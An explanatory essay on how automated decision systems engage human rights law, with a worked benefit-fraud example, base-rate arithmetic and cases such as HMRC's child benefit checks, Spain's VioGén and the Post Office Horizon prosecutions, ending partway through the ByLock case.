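# How automated decision systems breach human rights: fair trial, privacy, freedom of thought and expression, and equal treatment

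## What human rights law asks of an automated decision

Public bodies and companies use software to sort people, score them and make decisions about them. Courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, welfare offices to flag claims that look fraudulent, police forces to match faces, employers to screen applicants and online platforms to remove posts. Human rights law consists of treaties, and rulings on them, that limit what states may do to people and oblige states to protect people from one another. The main treaties are older than nearly all of this software and have no article on algorithms, so lawyers take rights that governments wrote with police officers, judges and censors in mind and work out what they require when a program does part of the job.

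Lawyers call any limit on a right an interference. An interference is a violation only if it has no legal justification. A tax office that reads bank records interferes with privacy, usually lawfully, and the same is true of much automated scoring.

### What counts as an algorithmic system

The broadest working definition comes from the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that promotes democracy, human rights and the rule of law and is separate from the European Union. In 2020 its Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems*. The recommendation defines algorithmic systems by what they do, "often using mathematical optimisation techniques". Their tasks include collecting, cleaning and classifying data, drawing inferences from it, ranking, recommending and deciding, and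 a system that does only one of these things is enough.

Because the definition includes the word "often", a program can fall within it without optimising anything or learning from data, and the ministers wrote elsewhere in the text of systems "whether learning or non-learning". A spreadsheet that adds a point for each late form is an algorithmic system, just as a neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) is. The system also does not have to hold data about the person it affects. The ministers pointed out that a system running on simulations or general rules can still harm people whose records it never used.

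This definition is broad enough to include e-mail spam filters, and by itself it does not show which systems deserve a close look. To identify those, the ministers used a second term, "high risk", for uses that can have serious consequences for individuals, or where an infringement is especially likely because people have no alternative to the system.

Some automated systems make decisions themselves, such as a platform filter that deletes a post on upload, while others only inform a human's decision, such as a risk score given to a judge. The Council of Europe's *Algorithms and Human Rights* (2018) argues that this distinction is much less clear in practice than on paper, because an official may lack the time, context or skills to do more than "rubber stamp" what the software proposes. Data protection law attaches special safeguards to solely automated decisions, meaning those in which no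 human meaningfully took part. Human rights treaties do not make this distinction, so if a city wrongly stops someone's benefit, the state is responsible whether a clerk or a program stopped it. Human involvement still counts as evidence, because a reviewer who really reopens a case can correct a bad score.

### How the Council of Europe listed the rights at stake

In that 2018 publication, completed in 2017, the Council of Europe first examined the rights one by one. In its programme for 2016 and 2017, the Committee of Ministers had asked for a study of the human rights implications of automated data processing. A committee of thirteen experts on internet intermediaries (search engines, social networks and other companies that carry other people's content) carried it out. Its members included law professors, practising lawyers and ministry officials, and Benjamin Wagner, an academic in Vienna,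 led the drafting. The committee gathered examples under eight headings: fair trial, privacy, expression, assembly, effective remedy, discrimination, social rights and public services, and free elections.

The list is best read as a set of concerns. The Council of Europe's experts said that it was incomplete and that it covered the rights most obviously at issue in public debate. They expressly left out the right to life, which smart weapons put at issue, and freedom of thought, which the ministers added in 2020. The experts also declined to treat human judgement as the ideal. They argued that people and programs make different mistakes, and that nobody could say which decided better without knowing more about how people decide.

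### The treaties and who enforces them

Three instruments do most of the work in Europe. The oldest is the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), which everyone calls the European Convention on Human Rights. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a United Nations treaty of 1966 with more than 170 member states. The Charter of Fundamental Rights belongs to the European Union and has had the force of a treaty since 2009. They overlap heavily:

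| Right | European Convention | Covenant | EU Charter | Test under the Convention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair trial | Article 6 | Article 14 | Articles 47, 48 | Overall fairness |
| Private life | Article 8 | Article 17 | Articles 7, 8 | Three-part test |
| Thought, conscience, religion | Article 9 | Article 18 | Article 10 | Absolute for inner belief; three-part test for acting on it |
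| Expression | Article 10 | Article 19 | Article 11 | Three-part test |
| Assembly and association | Article 11 | Articles 21, 22 | Article 12 | Three-part test |
| Effective remedy | Article 13 | Article 2(3) | Article 47 | A remedy that works in practice |
| No discrimination | Article 14 | Articles 2, 26 | Article 21 | Objective and reasonable justification |

The European Court of Human Rights enforces the Convention. Any person, group or non-governmental organisation can complain to it about a violation by a state, and one state can bring a case against another. Applicants must first use up domestic remedies. If the Court finds a violation, its judgment binds the state. Protection extends to everyone within a state's jurisdiction, including foreigners, as the Council of Europe stresses in its toolkit for public officials, which matters for software used at borders and in benefit offices.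 The Court does not hear cases against companies, so a worker dismissed by an employer's software has a case there only if the state did something wrong or failed to do something it should have done.

The Covenant reaches far more countries, but its enforcement is weaker. States report periodically to the Human Rights Committee, a body of eighteen independent experts, and those that have joined an optional protocol also let individuals complain to it. The Committee publishes its conclusions, but they lack the binding force of a court judgment. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states only when they are implementing EU law. In those cases, national judges must set aside domestic rules that conflict with the Charter, and they can refer questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Because data protection is EU law, the Charter covers much of member states' automated decision-making.

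### Four tests and one fraud score

Judges apply their existing tests to software, and these differ enough that the same system can pass one and fail another.

A city pays housing benefit to 20,000 households. It buys a program that uses no machine learning and gives each household points for a recent change of address, water use that looks too low for the number of people declared, late forms, and living in certain postcodes. The program refers any household above a set total to an investigator, who may stop the payments. It flags 1,000 households in a year.

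Article 6 guarantees a fair hearing before an independent tribunal when a decision settles a person's civil rights or a criminal charge. The score alone does neither, since it only sends a file to an investigator. But the Strasbourg Court treats most disputes over welfare payments as disputes over civil rights, so a household that loses its benefit can insist on a fair hearing when it appeals. Judges assess the proceedings as a whole, including whether the household could see and answer the evidence and whether it had a reasonable chance to put its own case, which lawyers call equality of arms. An early defect may not breach Article 6 if a later tribunal can reopen the facts, and the Court sometimes accepts limits such as secret evidence if other safeguards make up for them. Saving money does not justify an unfair hearing. People facing criminal charges have further minimum rights, including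 the right to question witnesses. If the tribunal gets the points sheet, listens to the household and decides the appeal from its lease and water bills, the city meets the requirements of Article 6.

Privacy works differently, because Article 8 is a qualified right: the state may limit it on conditions. Articles 9 to 11 have the same two-paragraph build, with the right in the first paragraph and the conditions in the second, though in Article 9 the conditions reach only part of the right. The Council of Europe sets out three conditions for officials:

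- The interference must have a basis in law, and the law must be public and precise enough for people to foresee how it will affect them. The Court once faulted rules on telephone tapping on this ground, partly because the technology had become so sophisticated.
- It must pursue one of the aims that the article lists, such as preventing crime or protecting the country's economic well-being.
- It must be "necessary in a democratic society". This is stricter than "reasonable" and looser than "indispensable". The government has to show a pressing social need and means in proportion to the aim.

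On the third condition states have some latitude, the "margin of appreciation", which shrinks where most of Europe has settled on a different practice.

According to *The Qualified Right to Freedom of Religion* (2020), an article on the case law under Article 9, the applicant must first show that the right is engaged and that the state interfered with it. This can be the hardest part of a case about software that runs out of sight. Here it is easy, because the city admits to comparing water records with benefit files. The interference is probably justified, since a published by-law names the four kinds of data, the aim is to protect public money, and the city deletes scores after a year. But judges would want to know whether a less intrusive method, such as checking households at random, would have caught as much fraud.

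Freedom of thought allows no such weighing. Under Article 9(2) a state may limit only the freedom to *manifest* a religion or belief, for instance in worship or teaching. Nothing in the article permits a limit on having one, so inner belief has absolute protection: no public interest, however pressing, can justify intruding on it. (The Convention's emergency clause complicates this, because Article 9 is missing from its list of rights that states may never suspend. The Covenant's equivalent list includes freedom of thought.)

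The city's program counts late forms and cubic metres of water and does not assess anyone's beliefs. Suppose the contractor adds a module that reads claimants' social media posts and guesses their political convictions. If that counts as an interference with inner thought, the city loses however much money the program recovers, because that protection is absolute. The city would therefore argue that guessing a belief leaves the person free to hold it, and that the complaint is really about privacy, where the interference can be balanced against other interests. The whole dispute would be about whether the guessing counts as an interference with thought.

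Article 14 of the Convention bans discrimination only in the enjoyment of "the rights and freedoms set forth in this Convention", so a claimant has to tie the complaint to another right, here private life. No such link is needed under the Covenant's Article 26, or under an optional protocol to the Convention that relatively few states have joined. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), which the Court's registry prepared and which does not bind the judges, sets out a two-step test. The first step is whether the state treated people in relevantly similar situations differently, or people in different situations alike. If it did, the second is whether there was an objective and reasonable justification, meaning a legitimate aim and proportionate means.

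A rule that mentions no protected group can fail this test. The Council of Europe's guidance page *Prohibition of discrimination* describes indirect discrimination as a general rule that has a disproportionately adverse effect on a particular group, whether or not anyone intended it. In the invented city, 4,000 of the 20,000 households belong to an ethnic minority, and many of them live in the postcodes that earn points. The program flags 500 of these 4,000 households (12.5%) and 500 of the other 16,000 (about 3.1%), so a minority household is four times as likely to face an investigator. Once claimants have shown that gap, the city has to justify it. It would at least need to show that postcodes uncover fraud the other indicators miss and that no fairer indicator would do. The city can't show this if it took the postcodes from an old list of "problem areas" and never checked them.

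So the city can violate Article 14 read together with Article 8 without violating Article 8 itself, a combination that the Court has long accepted. A change in the facts can also affect one finding without affecting the others. If the contractor claims the points table as a trade secret and the tribunal trusts the score without checking it, the hearing becomes unfair, but the gap between the groups stays the same. Dropping the postcodes may end the discrimination complaint, but it does not change the use of the water records. Without the published by-law, the city fails the first condition of Article 8, however accurate the program is. Accuracy helps a state argue that its means are proportionate, but it does not make a hearing fair for a claimant who never saw the evidence.

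Article 13 requires that anyone with an arguable complaint that a state has breached a Convention right can take it to a national authority able to examine the complaint and put things right. The Council of Europe's experts thought automated decisions made this especially difficult, because people may not know that a system has decided anything about them, on what basis, or whom to hold responsible. A letter saying only that "your file was selected for review" would leave the household in roughly that position.

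### What states and companies owe

States have a duty not to violate human rights, and they still have that duty when they buy the software from someone else. The Council of Europe's ministers said that allocating responsibility needs particular attention when a public body outsources a service or procures a system.

If the contractor sells the same program to private landlords, who use it to turn tenants away, no public authority is interfering with the tenants' rights. But the state still has positive obligations, which are duties to take active steps to protect people's rights. The Strasbourg Court has read most of these duties into the Convention. For algorithmic systems, the ministers said states should have laws and supervisors that "prevent, detect, prohibit and remedy" violations, whether a public body or a private company causes them. The state must take reasonable steps, but it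 does not have to guarantee every tenancy. The Court's registry notes that even a purely private act can be the source of the unequal treatment in an Article 14 case. A state that let landlords score tenants by ethnic origin and gave the tenants nowhere to complain would have a weak defence in Strasbourg.

The landlords and the contractor also have responsibilities, though less binding ones than the state's. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, rest on the state's duty to protect human rights, the company's responsibility to respect them and the victim's access to a remedy. Respecting rights means not causing or contributing to harm, and carrying out due diligence. Due diligence involves looking for harm that a product may do, acting on the findings and accounting for this publicly. In 2020 the Council of Europe's ministers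 applied this responsibility to everyone who designs, sells, deploys or services algorithmic systems. It covers firms of every size, though a small firm may meet it in simpler ways than a large one, and it holds even where the state neglects its own duties.

The Guiding Principles are not a treaty, and no court enforces them directly. Courts can act when a legislature has turned the Principles into law, or when a company's conduct breaks ordinary rules on equality, employment or personal data. A tenant with a bad score would therefore sue the landlord in a national court under those rules. The tenant could then go to the European Court of Human Rights only with a complaint against the state, for having inadequate rules or courts that failed to apply them.

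## How errors arise, multiply and get past human reviewers

Most systems that sort people, such as tenants or benefit claimants, run in a loop, and errors can enter at every step. An office collects and links records, a rule or model turns them into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a flag. An official then acts on the flag, and the result goes back into the files as data for the next round.

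### From records to a decision and back

In August 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, began a large check on child benefit, which it pays to about seven million families. Parents who leave the country can lose the benefit, so HMRC compared its list of recipients with the Home Office's flight records. It opened 23,794 enquiries, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

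The flight records were incomplete, and the matching treated a missing return journey as a sign that a family had emigrated. Families who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic of Ireland had only an outward journey in the data, as Dunton (2026) explains in *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*. Unused airline bookings also made families look as if they had emigrated, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reports that HMRC had run a pilot on 200,000 recipients, but a senior official said the pilot had probably looked at only 140 cases in Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to reveal the problem.

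Scoring models raise a different problem because they can learn only from recorded data. Researchers usually test reoffending scores against new arrests or convictions. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that many crimes never reach those records, and that police resources partly determine how many do. A high score may therefore partly reflect how closely the police watch a neighbourhood.

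The model outputs a probability, say 35%, and somebody has to decide whether that counts as high risk. A lower threshold catches more offenders but also flags more innocent people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this choice normative rather than empirical, because it sets how many innocent people an office will flag for each offender it catches. People can easily mistake it for a technical setting.

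In HMRC's pilot, staff began each enquiry by checking payroll records to see whether the parent was still earning wages in the UK. For the rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the enquiry. By the audit office's count, HMRC suspended payments to more than 8,000 eligible claimants without warning (The Detail puts the number of families above 17,000). HMRC found 38% of the matches it investigated in the rollout to be ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot.

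Finally, the results of past checks become training data. Suppose two districts have 10,000 claimants each, and 1% cheat in both. Investigators check 1,000 people at random in the first district and find ten cheats, then check 100 in the second and find one. A model that learns from the number of cases per district will rate the first district ten times as risky. The office will send more investigators there, and next year's figures will seem to confirm the model. Counting cases per check would avoid the mistake, as would some random checks everywhere.

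Often nobody can correct the figures this way. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends only if a judge releases that defendant. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Officials can also distort the records. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) cites studies of child welfare workers who altered a risk tool's inputs to get round scores they thought were wrong.

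### Why most flags can be wrong

Most of a fairly good model's flags are still wrong when what it detects is rare. Suppose a fraud model checks 1,000,000 benefit recipients, of whom 10,000 cheat, a base rate of 1%. The model catches 90% of the cheats, which is 9,000 people, and wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 honest recipients, which is 49,500. Only about 15% of its 58,500 flags are right. The table shows what happens as the rate of wrong flags falls.

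| Honest people wrongly flagged | Cheats flagged | Innocent people flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 | 15% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 90% |

In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $s$ the share of cheats the model catches and $f$ the share of honest people it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are correct is $\frac{bs}{bs + (1-b)f}$. When $b$ is small, the second term in the denominator can easily be much larger than the first.

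Overall accuracy does not show this. The model in the first row classifies 95% of the million recipients correctly, but a useless program that never flagged anybody would classify 99% correctly.

Real base rates are also low. The British government put benefit fraud at 2.2% in an October 2026 written answer, the UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). If the same share of recipients were committing fraud, about 29% of the flags from the model in the first row would be correct. A system used by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, had a similar hit rate. Over three years, two-thirds of the housing benefit claims it flagged as high risk were legitimate, according to WalesOnline's *DWP wrongly suspects hundreds of thousands of benefits claimants of fraud* (2024). The department had justified the rollout with a pilot in which two-thirds of the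 flagged claims were incorrect, according to *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) by Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that obtained the figures. HMRC's results also fell between pilot and rollout, so a pilot's hit rate is weak evidence of how a system will perform.

More data does not fix this. Buying more records does not change the number of cheats, which is still 10,000, and for at least half the flags to be right, the share of honest people wrongly flagged has to fall below about 0.9%. Extra data lowers that share only if it helps separate honest people from cheats who look the same in the existing records. Ten more years of flight data with the Dublin route missing would lead to the same mistake about the same families. In its 2020 recommendation, the Council of Europe warned that accuracy does not automatically rise with the size of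 a dataset, and that the number of errors grows with the number of people a system covers.

A different *kind* of evidence helps much more. Suppose clerks compare the 58,500 flags with payroll records, clear 80% of the innocent people and mistakenly clear 10% of the cheats. That leaves 9,900 innocent people and 8,100 cheats, so 45% of the remaining flags are correct, and nobody has lost a payment yet. HMRC gave up this kind of check when it moved the payroll search to the end.

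### When the flag shifts the burden of proof

If a flag only starts an investigation, an official has to find evidence, and most of the 49,500 innocent people may never notice. If the flag suspends payment until the recipient proves entitlement, the burden of proof falls on a group in which about 85% have done nothing wrong. Some of them will fail because a letter went to an old address or an employer lost the payslips. If one in ten of the innocent people fails, along with every cheat, the office ends payments to 13,950 people, more than a third of whom were entitled to the money. If it records the 4,950 innocent people among them as confirmed fraudsters, the next model will be trained on those errors. Australia's Robodebt scheme similarly left welfare recipients to disprove debts that a program had estimated.

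A rule that claimants must show they qualify does not by itself violate human rights, and the presumption of innocence in Article 6 protects only people facing a criminal charge. But the state has to justify the harm to those it wrongly flags, and this gets harder to do as their share grows. The timing of checks and suspensions also matters a great deal. When HMRC relaunched its checks in March 2026, it restored the early payroll search and gave claimants a month to prove eligibility before suspending payments.

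Offices have little financial reason to take such care. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a mathematical model of audits that sometimes accuse honest applicants, compares a firm with a planner who counts everyone's welfare. A firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations checks little and punishes severely, while the planner checks more and punishes less. The child benefit figures are consistent with this result. HMRC saved £60 million in the first rollout and had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants by the end of April 2026.

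### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Governments usually answer such criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. In its October 2026 answer, the DWP stated that no AI model refers claims directly for fraud investigation. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that a month later the department was testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. The safeguard depends on those staff noticing when the model is wrong.

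Reviewers can fail by following a machine's wrong advice, which psychologists call automation bias, or by rejecting its correct advice, which they call algorithm aversion. Older laboratory studies found signs of both. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, people who saw a risk score predicted defendants' behaviour better than people who did not see one, but worse than the score alone.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people work through 1,526 hiring scenarios for 16 occupations. In each, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview, whose qualifications the researchers had matched. Participants picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When a simulated AI's recommendations favoured one racial group, participants followed them up to 90% of the time, and some did so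 even when they rated the advice as poor.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by the European Commission researchers Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Participants had money at stake and chose between applicants in 12 pairs. They had either no AI, a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI that used both. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. Participants followed both AIs equally often, but even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. The researchers diagnosed algorithm aversion, because people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. This weak reliance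 did not stop the generic AI's bias from affecting decisions. Participants favoured women without AI, but discriminated against them with the generic AI.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also found that people rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Participants made an identification and then saw AI advice that contradicted it. Among the general public, 9.0% switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as did 3.9% of cadets at West Point, the US military academy.

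Studies of automation bias probably disagree largely because of who takes part and how much they care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers who had no stake in the task, and the evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did something like their real job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected an AI's errors less often when doing so took extra work. Laboratory results are hard to apply to a benefits officer with a queue of files, who is both an expert and short of time.

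Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised field trial covering 4,681 children in a US county where teams of social workers decide which reports of abuse to investigate. The teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that a child would end up in foster care, but only for a random set of families. Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21% relative to the control group, with no rise in the number of investigations. The workers did not simply follow the score, and the researchers estimated that people with the score did better than the score alone would have done. The teams had information that the model lacked, and they discussed each case.

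*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) randomised whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a similar tool's risk assessment at 1,891 bail hearings. The judge agreed with the tool's recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and 75% after seeing it, but made as many errors either way. The tool alone would have done worse, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble. The study covered only one judge, so it is weak evidence about courts in general.

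Police in Spain deferred far more often to VioGén, a program that scores the risk that a victim of domestic violence will suffer further abuse. Officers may overrule the score, but they accept it about 95% of the time, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). In a judicial review of 98 killings, the program had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. The review covered only women who died, so it cannot show how often officers should have overruled the program. The government announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

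### Laws that rely on a reviewer

Many laws treat a human reviewer as the main protection against bad software. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions taken solely by machine, fourteen stressed the official's discretion, and seven demanded "meaningful" human input without defining the term. He argued that people cannot provide the oversight these texts require. London police officers, for example, judged face recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. He also argued that the policies do harm, because they make flawed tools look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift blame onto front-line staff.

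The newer field trials count against the first claim in its strong form, since neither the social workers nor the Wisconsin judge simply deferred. But they fit Green's remedy rather well. He wants an agency to justify a system in writing, show evidence that its form of human review works, and win public approval before using it. Human review came with fewer injured children in one place and 95% acceptance in another, so a law that merely requires a reviewer guarantees neither result.

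The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but testing the reviewers is difficult. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that nobody can tell whether a machine has unduly swayed a reviewer without knowing the right outcome. In hiring, people disagree about what a fair outcome is.

### The case for trusting the model

Human decisions are often worse than the debate assumes. Asylum judges who receive cases at random differ enormously in how many claims they grant. The best-known evidence comes from a 2018 bail study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review. The law required judges in the study to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, and courts assigned cases to strict and lenient judges at random, so the researchers could estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

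"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, the paper's model could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Either change could have been made while reducing racial disparities. A model that only imitated the judges did better than they did, which suggests that much of their error was inconsistency.

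Later work narrows this result but doesn't overturn it. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with looser assumptions and found that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes. Replacing judges with a model improved decisions where they made such mistakes, but whether replacing them everywhere would help depended on the weight given to crime and to jailing. Angelova and colleagues (2025) found that a minority of 62 judges beat the algorithm, apparently by using details it lacked. The simulated model was also more sophisticated than most tools in use, which add up a few factors such as age and previous convictions. A good model can therefore beat many officials at prediction, but an office has to show that its own model does.

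Better prediction would still not give people reasons or a hearing. Green notes that an algorithm cannot adapt its rules to circumstances its designers never considered, and that people often get no notice and no real chance to inspect or challenge the result. The improved fraud model, with its 1% error rate, still flags 9,900 innocent people. Each of them needs to know which record caused the flag, and needs someone with the power to accept an explanation, such as that the family flew home through Dublin.

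The reasons officials give aren't always the real ones, as defenders of models can point out. In one experiment on bail, a rule using only two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the judges, although judges claim to weigh many. But people can still challenge a stated reason on appeal, even a poor one. An office using a model could give them the same opportunity if it disclosed the records and weights behind each score and a tribunal could reopen the facts.

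## Fair trial: software as evidence, risk scores in sentencing, and judges who use AI

Most benefits offices don't show claimants the records and weights behind a score. A criminal court has less choice about disclosure, because Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives the accused specific rights to challenge the prosecution's evidence. The accused must learn the charge promptly, have the time and facilities to prepare a defence, and be able to question the prosecution's witnesses. An independent and impartial tribunal must hear the case within a reasonable time and presume the accused innocent until proven guilty.

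The Strasbourg Court has read further duties into the word "fair", including equality of arms between prosecution and defence. Prosecutors must in principle hand over all the material evidence they hold, including evidence that helps the defence, and judges must give reasons that answer the defendant's main arguments. The Court leaves the admissibility of evidence to national law, so Article 6 does not ban any type of software output outright. The test is whether the defendant had a real chance to challenge the output.

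Judges developed these duties for witnesses and documents. A barrister can ask an eyewitness how far away she was standing. But the defence needs an accounting program's error logs, code and fault history to challenge its output, and these usually belong to the prosecutor or to a company.

### The Horizon prosecutions

From 1999 the British Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of these branches. Horizon added up a branch's sales, payments and cash deliveries to work out how much money the branch should hold. If a sub-postmaster counted less than that, the Post Office demanded the difference and often suspected theft. Many paid from their savings. Others signed off the accounts as balanced so they could open the next day, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

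Some of the shortfalls that Horizon showed were not real. In 2015 a sub-postmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland tried to record a transfer of £8,000 to a smaller branch. The screen froze, she pressed Enter several times, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. On paper the smaller branch had received £32,000, so it looked £24,000 short. In 2019 a High Court judge, ruling on a claim by 555 sub-postmasters, found that bugs like this one had caused false shortfalls in many branches. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing.

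About 1,000 people faced wrongful prosecution, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. The Post Office brought most of the cases itself, as English law allows, so the organisation that claimed to have lost the money also investigated the loss and controlled the evidence. In 2025, the public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, found that senior people at the Post Office had known the original Horizon system could make errors but had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", according to RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*.

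The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, but appeals were slow, and many people did not want to return to court. Parliament then passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which overturned every conviction in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met conditions on dates, offences and the use of Horizon, without anyone re-examining the individual cases. Scotland passed its own act. By 23 October 2025 officials had assessed 1,002 cases and identified 611 people whose convictions the UK Act had quashed, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026).

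The Act probably cleared some people who had stolen, which ministers accepted. It also meant that a legislature overturned court verdicts, which fits badly with the judicial independence that Article 6 protects. The government judged the Act better than leaving innocent people convicted for years more, and that seems right given how slowly the appeals were moving.

### The presumption that computers work

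English law has long presumed that a mechanical instrument was in working order unless there is evidence that it was not. Between 1984 and 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act kept computers outside this rule in criminal cases. Anyone relying on a computer record had to show that nobody had misused the computer, and that it had either worked properly or had no fault that affected the output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, its law reform body. Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords that this was partly because the Post Office had asked for the repeal to make prosecuting easier (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026).

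Since then, a prosecutor has been able to use a printout as evidence without proving that the system behind it was reliable, unless the defence produces some evidence of a fault. This is workable for a simple instrument such as a speedometer, which anyone can test. But the evidence of faults in Horizon was in Fujitsu's and the Post Office's files. To persuade a judge to let her see them, a sub-postmaster had to point to a fault, which she could not do without the files. Seema Misra, who blamed Horizon at her trial in 2010, went to prison on her son's tenth birthday, when she was eight weeks pregnant.

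The European Court of Human Rights allows presumptions against a defendant. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988) it held that states must keep them within reasonable limits, which depend on what is at stake and on whether the defence can still contest the presumption. A presumption fails the second part of that test if the defendant can rebut it only with documents the prosecutor is withholding.

How much the presumption contributed to the convictions is disputed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports that its writer knew of no case in which anyone had quoted the presumption against a sub-postmaster. According to BCS, the professional body for computing, the Ministry of Justice blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argued that changing the presumption would not prevent them. But Lord Beamish, who has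 read many of the trial transcripts, told the Lords about judges who dismissed out of hand any suggestion that the computer was wrong. A presumption can affect a trial even if nobody cites it, because it influences which questions seem worth asking.

Section 69 might not have protected the sub-postmasters even if it had remained in force. In *R v Shephard* (1993) the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working, and the Post Office had Fujitsu witnesses ready to testify that Horizon was reliable. The ministry is probably right that disclosure mattered most. But requiring a prosecutor to prove that a system works gives the prosecutor a reason to look for its faults, and gives the defendant grounds to ask what the prosecutor found.

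In February 2026 peers proposed to bring section 69 back. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister, accepted that the presumption can be an enormous obstacle for defendants, but objected that the amendment would also cover text messages, medical records and vehicle licensing printouts, and could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. In March the peers proposed a narrower version, recorded in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Most text messages would have been admitted without argument. Lord Arbuthnot also told the House that the minister had written to him about stricter rules in France, Germany and India, where the courts have not come to a standstill.

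The peers withdrew the amendment after the minister promised to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts conduct cases. Lord Arbuthnot pointed out that this left the presumption in place, and the bill became law on 29 April 2026 without changing it. Two days later, the agenda of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) included rules "to encourage compliance with existing statutory conditions for admissibility" of computer evidence. Such rules can make lawyers ask about reliability earlier, but they cannot reverse the burden. Meanwhile, the Post Office was opposing an appeal by a woman, now dead, whose conviction rested on Capture, a program that some branches used before Horizon.

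The United States has considered treating machine evidence differently depending on its type. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply when a party offers machine output without an expert witness. If a human giving the same opinion would count as an expert, the output would have to pass the reliability test for expert testimony. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. This answers the minister's worry about everyday records fairly well, since a text message is not an expert opinion. But in May 2026 the committee recommended no action for now (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2026), and it will study a revised draft.

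### ByLock and data that the state would not share

The Strasbourg Court's main ruling on digital evidence concerned a Turkish case. After the attempted coup of July 2016, Turkish prosecutors charged tens of thousands of people with belonging to the movement they blamed for it, which the state classes as an armed terrorist organisation. The main evidence was often their use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. The intelligence service had obtained the app's server data and drawn up lists of users. Turkish courts treated using the app as enough to prove membership, whatever the messages said.

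Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a former teacher, received a prison sentence of more than six years on that basis. In September 2023 the Grand Chamber, the largest formation of the European Court of Human Rights, found by 16 votes to 1 that his trial had been unfair, according to the Court's *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023). By 11 votes to 6 it also found a breach of Article 7, which forbids punishment without law, because the Turkish courts had in effect made using an app a crime.

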